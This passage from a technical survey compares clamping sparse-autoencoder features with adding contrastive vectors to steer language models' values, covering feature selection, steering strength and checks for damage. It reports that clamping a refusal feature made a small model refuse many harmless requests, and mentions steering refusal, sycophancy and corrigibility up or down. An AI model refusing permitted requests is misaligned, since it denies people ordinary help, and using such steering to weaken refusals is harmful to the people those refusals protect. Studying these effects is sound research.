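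Louapre suggests that clamping might help partly because it prevents overshooting. Once the model has started writing about the tower, the feature activates on its own. If its activation on a token is already 4.77, adding 8.5 raises it to about 13.3, well into the range that produced gibberish, whereas clamping sets it to 8.5.

The other possible explanation is that clamping overcomes "suppressor" features that counteract the steering. There is some evidence that such features exist. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) identifies 26 features in Llama 3.3 70B that help the model correct itself under steering. Removing them made self-correction much less common, while removing random features with similar activity did not. But overshooting seems the better explanation, because the clamping formula gives no reason to expect clamping to overcome suppressors.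 With ReLU or JumpReLU, z_f is never negative, so clamping to 8.5 never adds more than 8.5 units.

Louapre tested only one feature in one model, and he chose the value 8.5 because it worked best for adding. Wu and colleagues tested far more concepts, but there is some doubt about whether they implemented clamping correctly. Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and scored much better on the same benchmark after selecting and labelling the features differently, so clamping does not always fail on Gemma. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) recommends adding for steering vectors that researchers train directly, because it is simpler and needs less computation, and because the theoretical stability of clamping brought little practical benefit.

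Neither operation is clearly better for raising a feature, and the choice of feature probably matters more. None of these experiments tested a feature that represents a value. Such a feature might stay active through much of an answer about a moral dilemma, which would make the difference between clamping and adding larger than it is for a landmark feature.

### Obtaining an autoencoder

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, and large dictionaries can waste much of it on inactive features. In Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary, which had about a million features, roughly 2% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In the largest, which had 34 million, 65% were never active, leaving about 12 million usable features.

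Training a sparse autoencoder on less data saves money but changes which features it learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Those trained on 25 or 50 million reconstructed activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. But in one set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, closely matched a feature learned from 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same value feature.

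Many researchers download a public autoencoder instead of training their own. Gemma Scope covers Google's Gemma 2 models, Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope covers models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The website Neuronpedia hosts many public features with labels and lets visitors steer with them. However, researchers who use public autoencoders are limited to the models and layers that somebody else chose. For example, the collection Louapre used covered only seven of Llama's 32 layers.

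Some public autoencoders are trained on base models, while the models people want to steer are usually chat models. Chat training may create habits of deference or caution that a base-model autoencoder could not have learned. An autoencoder trained on a chat model can also miss features if its training text lacks chats. Templeton and colleagues used activations from the finished chat model, but their training text contained no conversations in the chat format. Features for dialogue and assistants were still active on chat prompts, so some features clearly carry over, but a value feature needs to be checked separately.

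### Missing, split and unstable features

Even a well-trained dictionary may have no feature for the value you want to shift. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in text, the larger a dictionary must be to have a feature for it, and they describe their own set of features as incomplete. Contrastive vectors don't have this problem, because anyone who can write examples of a value can compute a vector for it.

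Other values may be spread across several features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes earlier work in which larger dictionaries replaced one general feature with several specific ones. Loyalty might split into separate features for family, employers and football clubs, and clamping the family feature would do little for the other kinds of loyalty. A specific feature can also activate in place of a general one. In one example, a feature for words starting with L could fail to activate on "lion" because a feature for that word was active instead. Zeroing a general loyalty feature would miss any cases where only a narrower feature was active.

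Steering several Eiffel Tower features at once scored only marginally better overall than steering one. Louapre found 19 such features across the seven layers and steered eight from the middle layers together. Fluency and instruction following improved slightly, but mentions of the tower fell slightly. He suspects that the features were largely redundant, though his search for the best combination of steering strengths was noisy and may have missed it.

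The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only those weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder. In Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and after nine training runs about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder still had no match in any of the others. Autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activation levels were more consistent than those with TopK.

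Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings that predicted where they would be active, so they were not all noise. A dictionary with no loyalty feature is therefore poor evidence that the model has no direction for loyalty, because another training run might have found one. Contrastive vectors built from a few hundred examples are more stable. To repeat a clamping experiment, researchers need the exact autoencoder as well as the feature's number and label.

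## Finding the features that move a value

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, and the researcher has to find the few, if any, that shift the chosen value. The researcher can start with the features' labels, but as Anthropic found with its "gender bias awareness" feature, a label describes the texts that activate a feature, not the effect of steering with it. Steering with a feature that is active on discussions of fairness, for example, may not make a model fairer.

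### What a label leaves out

The effect of steering a feature depends on how the later layers use its decoder direction. A feature could be labelled "fairness" whether the model uses it to favour equal shares or only to predict that words like "unfair" are about to appear.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a feature in Qwen3 1.7B, a small chat model, that is most active on passages in which an AI points out that it is only an AI. When asked about its identity, the unsteered model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers. Adding the feature's direction at about a third of the usual activation norm made the model sound like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared, when the push should have produced more of them. The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where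 subtracting the direction of a similar feature made the model speak as "we" in coherent text.

### Searching the labels

Searching a site like Neuronpedia for "fairness" takes seconds and needs no examples, but most labelled features steer badly. Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma 2 9B with 100 randomly chosen Neuronpedia features and scored the answers against the features' labels. The results were about as poor as those in AxBench. Features they had picked using labelled forum posts did better, even when scored against their original Neuronpedia labels. So some public labels predict the effect of steering, but you can't tell which ones from a search.

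In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable features steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from some examples and then predict which other texts would activate it, and they scored the share of correct predictions. They measured steering with AxBench's overall score.

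They then compared every pair of autoencoders to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. It did in about 65% of pairs, which gives a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298 (1 would mean it always did, and 0 that it did half the time). The correlation was highest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and slightly negative among the least sparse, though there were only 15 autoencoders at each level of sparsity. Because these figures compare whole autoencoders, a researcher can't use them to choose which of two fairness features to clamp.

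Wang and colleagues also report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears once they select the features that steer best. But the correlation they cite, −0.07, is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection. An autoencoder that steers badly before selection has more room for a large percentage improvement, so more interpretable autoencoders could still steer better afterward.

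### Comparing activations on contrasting texts

Researchers can also find features using the same positive and negative texts that they would use to build a contrastive vector. They run the texts through the autoencoder, average each feature's activation over each set, and rank the features by the difference. Some researchers compare how often each feature is active instead of how strongly.

Badly matched examples cause the same problem here as they do for a contrastive vector, and one remedy is to use two comparison sets. *Steering grids* looked for features behind small models' tendency to answer open questions about themselves in a fixed vocabulary, such as that of philosophy of mind. It compared answers that used the vocabulary with answers to the same questions that didn't, and also with answers about things like recipes. Suppressing the top feature cut the vocabulary to between 9% and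 40% of its usual rate, depending on the model. However, a different feature among Qwen's top 50 only appeared to change the model's voice, because the text was becoming incoherent.

The exact order of features ranked 51 to 150 may matter little. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma 2 2B with the 100 highest-ranked features for a task. They then kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random draws steered better than the original 100. Luck alone would favour the best of 32 draws, so this doesn't show that the ranking is useless.

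### Measuring the information in a feature

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, replaces the difference in averages with a measure from information theory. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of the positive texts and a share q of the negative ones, and let m be the average of p and q. The feature's score is

j = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. The score, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the amount of information that seeing the feature on or off gives about which set a text came from.

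Mutual information gives higher scores to features that are almost never active on one of the two sets of texts. A feature active on 20% of the positive texts and none of the negative ones scores 0.108 bits. A feature active on 60% of the positive texts and 40% of the negative ones scores only 0.029 bits, although the difference is 20 percentage points in both cases.

The main version of Morise builds a steering vector one feature at a time, rather than simply taking the features with the highest scores. At each step, it adds the feature that should bring the model's whole pattern of active features closest to the pattern on the target texts. It also rules out features that would move the model too far from ordinary text.

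The test was to make a model ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. The method produced the intended type 95% of the time on average in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 88% for ranking features by their difference in mean activation divided by the standard deviation. Most of the gap came from questions about scope. The method needed between 10,000 and 16,000 labelled texts for each type, whereas a few hundred are enough for a stable contrastive vector.

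A second experiment applied a simpler version of the method to harmful and harmless replies to harmful requests. Of the ten most influential features, only four were active on safety-related content or on phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six tended to be active on phrases like "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Searching the feature labels for "safety" would probably have missed these six.

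### Ranking by similarity to a contrastive vector

Anyone who already has a contrastive vector for a value, such as the one Yu and colleagues built for care, can compute its cosine similarity to every decoder direction and keep the closest features. This takes almost no compute, but the quality of the ranking depends on how well the vector captures the value.

In the earlier three-axis case, badly matched examples gave v = (2, 0, 2), an equal mix of the value and formality. A feature for the value alone, with direction (1, 0, 0), and one for formality alone, with direction (0, 0, 1), both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to v, so the ranking can't separate them. But a researcher who reads the labels may notice that one is about formality and drop it. This is an advantage over adding v, which always adds formality too.

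Liu and colleagues compared decoder directions with those of linear classifiers trained on the same activations. The features that ranked highest on contrasting texts were usually also the most similar to the classifier's direction. Some low-ranked features were similar too, perhaps because the autoencoder had split one concept into several features. Liu and colleagues take similarity as a sign that a feature will steer well, but agreement between two rankings is only indirect evidence.

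The reference direction also has to steer well itself. In one of their tasks, about conflicting knowledge, adding the classifier's direction to Gemma 2 2B gave a success rate of 42.4%, compared with 41.1% without steering. Adding the difference of means gave 60.3%. A feature that closely matched the classifier's direction would probably have been a poor choice here.

### Taking the features active on "your values"

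Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, found candidate features without contrasting texts. Their prompt told the model to answer questions according to "your values". They took the 25 features most active on those two words and, one feature at a time, multiplied the activation on those words by 100. Multiplying works here because the features are already active. They then had two small chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, play invented people with different jobs and personalities, and measured 17 values with questions from ValueBench.

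Only the questionnaire results, not this selection, showed which values a feature moved and in which direction. A feature could raise a value for some roles, lower it for others and leave it unchanged for the rest. On average, one feature shifted about four of the 17 values.

Kang and colleagues checked whether these patterns held for new roles and new questions. For each feature and value, they used cosine similarity to compare the shares of roles in which the value went up, went down or stayed the same. Averaged over the ten reported values, the similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 for ten features in Gemma and from 0.82 to 0.99 for ten in Llama.

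These similarity scores overstate how consistent a feature's effects are across roles. For example, a feature could raise a value for 10% of the original roles and lower it for none, then do the opposite for the new roles. The similarity would still be 0.99, because the value stays the same for the other 90% of roles in both sets. The method also edits the words "your values", so it needs a prompt that contains them.

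### Scoring features by their effect on the output

The most direct way to address the problem with labels is to turn a feature up and see what the model does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes two scores that separate what activates a feature from what the feature makes the model write.

Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The logit lens finds these tokens by treating the direction as if it were the model's final activation and converting it directly into a logit for every token, skipping the model's remaining layers.

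The input score measures how far the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens it promotes. For up to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly, they note the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = (noted tokens that are on the list) / (all noted tokens)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature, adding ten times the activation of the most active feature. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability p and the size of the vocabulary V, they compute

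P = (1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the value of P without the edit. For a highly ranked token, the first factor is nearly 1, so the output score is roughly the probability that the feature has given to one of its own tokens.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. One layer 8 feature was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it did nothing until the model started repeating "school". A layer 22 feature that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

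Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The rest produced their listed tokens more often, at about one per short continuation instead of 0.5 to 0.6. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score uses the same list of tokens. AxBench is a more independent test. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the overall AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to AxBench's published scores, which were lower than the unfiltered scores they measured themselves.

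AxBench pairs each feature with a concept, so discarding a feature seems to discard its concept too. The higher average after discarding features may therefore partly reflect concepts that are easier to steer. Someone who wants to steer towards loyalty can't substitute an easier concept, such as hair.

Wang and colleagues propose a score that needs no list of tokens. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes, in either direction. Selecting the features with the largest changes gave AxBench scores of 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.399 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 for the output score. These gains of 41%, 37% and 13% are all below the average gain of 52.52% that they report. They also tried several groups of features for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, which may overstate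 how well the method works.

Both scores can weed out features with little effect on the output, but neither can find a feature for a particular value. *Look Before You Steer* therefore combines an output test with contrasting texts. It takes the 300 features whose activity differs most between harmful requests and neutral text and drops those with too little effect on the output. For each remaining feature, it looks for the smallest push that raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points. In layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of the 100 remaining features did not reach that threshold within the range tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 candidates passed the output test and reached the threshold. It seems unlikely that so many features represent refusal, and a comparison with random features would have shown whether any strong push has the same effect.

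The study also found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need smaller pushes. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B, though much weaker in Llama. A researcher can calculate how many close neighbours a feature has from the decoder weights before steering. But pushing along such a feature also moves the residual stream along its neighbours, so the easiest features to steer with may be the least specific.

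### Concepts and functions

An output test on one neutral prompt is reliable only if a feature has much the same effect in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using Gemma 2 2B and three autoencoders. They removed one active feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature is a reliable steering direction, removing it should change those scores in a similar way each time.

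They distinguish features for concepts, such as which country a city is in, from features for functions, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They call the concept features "value-like", meaning a stored value in programming, not a moral value. Of 10,632 concept features with enough data, only 25 had one consistent direction of effect. About a fifth had effects that stayed within a few directions, and most of the others showed no clear pattern. Of 239 function features, three had one consistent direction.

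Function features can still matter a great deal. In one task, the model had to learn from the prompt which label went with which words. Removing nine function features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average. However, the function features' effect on the output depended on the answer the prompt called for.

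A value may work more like a function than a concept. Favouring loyalty means answering "stay" when somebody asks about leaving a cousin's garage, and "no" when they ask whether to reveal a friend's secret. A feature that produced both answers would have no fixed set of words to promote, so its output score could be close to zero. The results by layer also suggest this, since the middle layers, where contrastive vectors tend to work best, had low input and output scores. Filtering by output score might therefore remove the features that shift a value.

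Hoang and colleagues studied facts and simple operations, and they removed features instead of clamping them to high levels. A strong clamp might have more uniform effects than removing features. Even so, the safest way to test a value feature is to steer with it on questions about that value.

### How much labelled data is still needed

Training a sparse autoencoder takes no labelled examples, but much of this advantage is lost when selecting features to steer values. Ranking features by activation or by similarity to a contrastive vector requires texts already sorted by value. Kang and colleagues avoided this requirement, but needed a scored questionnaire to learn what their features did. The output score requires no examples, but it is only useful once there are candidates to filter. When Jørgensen and Hansen left the output score out of their procedure, steering got only modestly worse,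 which suggests that the labelled posts accounted for most of the steering effect.

A researcher with well-matched examples could get a contrastive vector by subtracting two averages. Looking for features is useful because it splits that difference into parts, some of which can then be left out or clamped only where they are active. A sensible procedure would be to use the matched examples to shortlist features, then steer with each one on a test of the value. This can take a lot of compute. *Look Before You Steer* tested 100 features at eight strengths on 100 prompts, or 80,000 answers for one layer of one model. The best of 100 candidates will also look good partly by luck, so its effect needs checking on questions that weren't used to choose it.

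## Setting the strength and telling a changed value from a damaged model

After finding a vector or feature, a researcher still has to choose how strongly to apply it. The edit must be strong enough to change the model's values but not so strong that it damages the model. At intermediate strengths, the model's questionnaire score may change even though its values haven't.

### Why raw coefficients can't be compared

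Papers often state steering strength as a raw multiplier, the α in h + αv. The effect of a given α depends on the norm of v and the typical norm of the activations it is added to, and both differ between studies. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the same procedure to steer a Llama model with coefficients of 8 to 14 and a Gemma model with coefficients of 200 to 1,200. A difference in activation norms seems to explain this gap better than the paper's main explanation, which is that the models' decoder directions follow different norm conventions. The paper's formula divides each direction by its norm before scaling it, which removes any effect of those conventions.

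Relative strength deals with both lengths. The researcher scales the steering direction to length 1, measures the average activation norm r at the layer, and divides:

ρ = α / r

An edit with ρ = 0.10 is a tenth as long as a typical activation at that layer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gives norms for three chat models, at layer 19 or 20:

| Model | Average norm | α that gives ρ = 0.10 | ρ when α = 10 |
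|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1,577 | 158 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | 77 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 3.5 | 0.29 |

An edit of 10 units is large in Llama and negligible in Qwen. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) warns that norms grow with model size, but that pattern isn't dependable across model families, since the largest of these three models has by far the smallest norm.

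The average norm also depends on which tokens are included. The figure of 1,577 is the average over the prompt tokens, including the chat-format markers. Over the tokens that Qwen generates, the average is only about 840, so an edit of 158 units has a ρ of 0.19 there. Yu and colleagues instead average over the last tokens of 10,000 web documents. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the edit to each token's own norm, so it doesn't need an average.

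For clamping with a decoder direction of length 1, the relative strength ρ on a token is (c − z_f)/r. When Louapre clamped his Eiffel Tower feature to 8.5, ρ was about 0.5 on tokens where the feature was inactive and about 0.2 where it was already at its highest observed level. A clamping study should therefore report the average edit as well as the clamp level. Methods that rotate an activation, or move it part of the way towards another one, have no equivalent of α, so they can only be compared with the others by their results.

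Edits with the same relative strength, ρ, can have different effects, so researchers still have to measure what each edit does. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with a fear vector, found activation norms of 244 to 391 in the layers it edited, while the difference between fearful and neutral examples had a norm of only 33 to 59. Moving the model from one group's average to the other's takes a ρ of about 0.14, and a ρ of 1 would move it about seven times too far. *Look Before You Steer* scaled its edits by the layer's norm, yet in Gemma 2 2B its usual range of coefficients made the text incoherent at layer 24, where the norm was 2.5 times that at layer 22.

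### Tuning on one set of questions and testing on another

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows how to measure this. Raj steered four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters with contrastive vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility. Raj built each vector from one set of questions, chose the layer and strength using a second, and ran the final test on a third.

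At the chosen layer, Raj tried four strengths in each direction and measured accuracy on three tests of general ability. The best known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each behaviour and direction, Raj kept the strength that moved the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of the three tests by more than a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, Raj compared the limit with the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval, and then fixed the settings.

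The probability of the target answer moved almost as much on new questions (0.124 on average) as on the tuning questions (0.125). General ability was preserved less reliably. When edits could lower it by at most one point, no edit qualified in 32 of the 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed on new questions for both behaviour and ability. With a three-point limit, 40 of 55 passed, and with a five-point limit, 43 of 56. The failures at one point may be partly due to noise, because even a harmless edit can exceed such a tight limit by chance.

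A budget limits damage only to the abilities it measures. At the settings chosen with the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average. Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Still, anyone steering a model's advice should include a test of multi-step reasoning in the budget, since advice depends on it.

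Raj also tested whether any vector of the same size would have worked as well. For each setting, Raj tried 20 random directions of the same length and 20 vectors built from the same examples with the positive and negative labels shuffled. As a stricter control, Raj scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. The average shift was close to zero in all three cases. A study of values needs the same comparison, because any disturbance to the model can shift a questionnaire score.

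### What clamping one feature cost a small model

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on the side effects of clamping. The work dates from 2024 and 2025 and used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, so the numbers may not carry over to current large models. It also studied refusal, which is a behaviour and not a value, although clamping a value feature would involve exactly the same operation.

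O'Brien and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on layer 6. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each one to 12 on 250 test prompts, chose the feature that most increased refusals of harmful requests, and ran the full set of tests with it clamped to 10 and to 12.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
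|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Cautious system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Clamp to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamp to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Clamp to 12 on flagged prompts only | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

With the feature clamped at 12, the model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, and it picked option C far more often than any other. The researchers found no refusals among its answers to the ability tests, so caution doesn't explain the loss. The autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't explain it either, because the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K when they ran it on the reconstructions without clamping anything.

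Clamping a feature for Western philosophy also lowered the scores, in some cases more than clamping the refusal feature did. The same trade-off appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80% but lowered MMLU from 68% to 59% and GSM8K from 79% to 61%.

The two refusal columns show that, without steering, the model refused harmful requests 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The gap was 50 points with the feature set to 10 and 28 points with it set to 12. So the feature made the model refuse more requests of both kinds and made it worse at telling the two apart. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this, and the increase in refusals would have looked like a large success.

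In the remedy shown in the last row, a separate classifier checks each prompt and turns the clamp on only if the request looks harmful. This kept most of the benefit with little downside, but it depends on the classifier. Weaker clamps can also help. Clamping two refusal features at 4 cut the success rate of one automated attack from 54% to 13%, while the MMLU score fell by three points and the GSM8K score didn't fall.

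Clamping may be able to do better than this. The researchers used a small dictionary, and they picked layer 6 because its autoencoder had the lowest training loss, not because steering worked best there. They also didn't test a contrastive vector on the same tasks, so their results show that clamping can hurt performance, but not that it hurts performance more than adding a vector does.

### Matching methods before comparing them

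Comparing features at the same clamp value can mislead, as O'Brien and colleagues' top two features show. When each was clamped to 12, the first made the model refuse 96% of harmful requests and the second 79%, but the first lowered the MMLU score by 33 points and the second by only 11. Lowering the first to 10 makes the MMLU scores nearly equal, at 58.6% and 57.5%, and narrows its lead on harmful requests from 17 points to 12. The second feature then looks like the better choice for many purposes, because the model refuses 19% of harmless requests instead of 41% and scores 77% on GSM8K instead of 70%.

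To compare a clamped feature with a contrastive vector fairly, the researcher finds the strongest setting of each that keeps the model's loss of ability within the same limit, then compares how far the value has moved at those two settings. If one method moves the value further at every limit, it is better for that value in that model. If the order changes with the limit, the better method depends on how much loss the user can accept.

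Matching on ρ alone isn't enough, because edits of the same length can do different amounts of damage. In one of Yu and colleagues' models, features lowered MMLU scores more than vectors did at the same ρ. A researcher also can't assume that a range that is safe for one method is safe for the other, even though Anthropic found a range that suited all the features it tested in Claude 3 Sonnet. It's best to match on several ability tests, since the two refusal features above were level on MMLU but seven points apart on GSM8K.

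### Damage that ability tests and standard checks miss

Multiple-choice tests can't detect damage to a model's writing. In *Steering grids*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined the text that the three small models in the table of norms wrote, including the answers in which the self-disclaimer feature made Qwen3 1.7B write like a contemplative philosopher.

Those answers, at a ρ of about 0.3, passed the usual check for broken text, which flags an answer if the same word occurs six times in a row, one character repeats more than 20 times, or the answer is shorter than 20 characters. But the model had begun to repeat phrases, and the variety of its words, measured as the number of distinct words divided by the total, had fallen to 46% of its usual level. Only 12 of 96 answers had normal variety and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, so Qwen's new voice came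 mostly from damage to the model.

Pushing down Gemma 2 2B's self-disclaimer feature at a ρ of about 0.26 made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 6%, and cut the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%. The switch to "we" was real rather than a sign of damage, since the variety of the answers stayed at 98% of normal. A researcher who tests a value feature at only one strength could miss a change like this.

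Another common check measures how predictable the steered text is to the unsteered model, on the assumption that broken text will be hard to predict. Here it favoured the wrong answers, because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a new voice. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features with both checks, only one passed as a candidate for a coherent change of voice, and its output was fragments of a disclaimer separated by commas.

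They also tried suppressing three Qwen features together, for philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Pushing any one of them down by 500 units left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Pushing all three down by 500 kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes, such as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)" for the difficulty level of a soup. This happened in 7 of 72 answers.

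However, the three edits combined are 1.91 times as long as one, or about 955 units. The factor would be √3, about 1.73, if the directions were at right angles, but they overlap slightly. The fair comparison is therefore with one feature pushed down by 1,000 units, which produced such codes in 1 of 90 answers. Edits of the same size along fifty random directions produced 6 apparent cases in 2,400 answers, nearly all of them false alarms. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, produced none in 360 answers.

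So the size of the edit doesn't explain the invented codes. But by the standard check, the random directions broke 8.5% of answers, twice as many as the three features did, and they cut variety to 65% of normal, the same as the single feature. The difference between features and random directions was clearer in the other models. In Gemma, turning up three features together broke 58% of answers to everyday requests, compared with 2% for random directions of the same size. In Llama, suppressing features cut variety to less than a third of normal, while random directions left it at 90%.

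It is less clear that suppressing several features together has an effect that suppressing one can't. In Llama, suppressing a single feature as strongly as the set of three reduced variety about as much. The codes in Qwen suggest a difference, but with 7 cases against 1, the margins of error overlap. Either way, anyone suppressing several loyalty features at once should calculate ρ from the combined edit and check the model's recipes as well as its moral advice.

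The study tested adding and subtracting directions, but not clamping. Nobody has compared its variety thresholds with human readers' judgments, and its autoencoders for Qwen and Gemma came from the base models rather than the chat models.

### What a questionnaire score can hide

Many tests of values don't involve any written text. Yu and colleagues, for example, compute their expected ratings directly from the model's output probabilities, after rescaling those of the available ratings to add up to 1:

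score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5)

This scoring method gives the same result every time, but it also gives a broken model a score. If steering leaves all five ratings equally likely, the score is 3 on every item. A model that used to average 2 on loyalty then seems to value loyalty more, and one that used to average 4 seems to value it less.

Rescaling the probabilities of the five ratings to sum to 1 can make damage to the model harder to notice. If the ratings together have only 2% of the probability, and the rest is on words that don't answer the question, the rescaled score won't show it. Recording the total before rescaling would reveal the problem. A bias toward one answer option, such as Phi-3 Mini's bias toward C, can also be mistaken for a change in values.

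Agreement bias can affect a model that still works well. Suppose a model rates all five moral foundations at 3.0, and steering towards loyalty raises loyalty to 3.8 and the other four to 3.7. The model has mostly become more willing to agree with whatever it reads. Subtracting its mean rating (3.0 before steering, 3.72 after) from its loyalty rating reduces the rise in loyalty from 0.8 points to 0.08. Yu and colleagues made this correction for the PVQ-21 questionnaire but not for their main measure, the MFQ-2.

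The correction can itself create false side effects. If loyalty alone rises by one point, the mean rises by 0.2, and the other four foundations appear to fall by 0.2 even though they did not change. A study of side effects should therefore report both corrected and uncorrected scores.

A few quick checks help distinguish the possible explanations. The table lists the expected result of each check for an edit meant to raise loyalty.

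| Check | The value changed | The model agrees with everything | The output is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a statement, so that agreeing means rejecting loyalty | Its rating falls | Its rating rises | Both versions get similar ratings |
| Change the order of the options | The same answer wins | "Agree" wins wherever it stands | The same letter or position tends to win |
| Reverse the sign of the edit | The score moves the other way | The score may also move the other way | The score may move the same way |
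| Ask for advice on a real choice, with the user leaning each way in turn | The advice favours loyalty both times | The advice follows the user | The advice repeats itself or misses the question |

The last check is to rate the model's free-text answers, which takes the most work but is closest to how people use a chat model. Raj found that vectors that worked on multiple-choice questions did not always work in free text. A second model rated written answers to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, without knowing which answers came from a steered model. For sycophancy, the vector worked as intended, with an average score of 1.35 when it was subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when it was added. For refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score, to 2.51. For hallucination, both directions raised the score from 1.86 to about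 2.08. A vector that makes a model invent more facts whether added or subtracted is probably just disturbing the model.

Free text has problems as evidence too. Raj didn't compare the second model's ratings with those of human readers, and 24 prompts is a small sample. Raj also left out 12 of the 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each never ended. All 12 were from Llama 3.1, with either refusal steered down or hallucination steered up. An endless answer is hard to rate for hallucination, but it should still count as damage from the edit.

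## Benchmark comparisons on topics and concepts

Most direct comparisons of features with contrastive vectors have used topics as targets, because it is easier to score whether a text mentions dinosaurs than whether it favours loyalty. In AxBench, the best known of these comparisons, Wu and colleagues compared twelve ways of making a model bring up a given concept, including prompting, further training and steering.

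### How AxBench works

The concepts in AxBench are feature labels from Neuronpedia, most of them written by small OpenAI models. Wu and colleagues took 500 labels for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one. Typical labels are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "biographical information about a person". About a quarter concern computer code.

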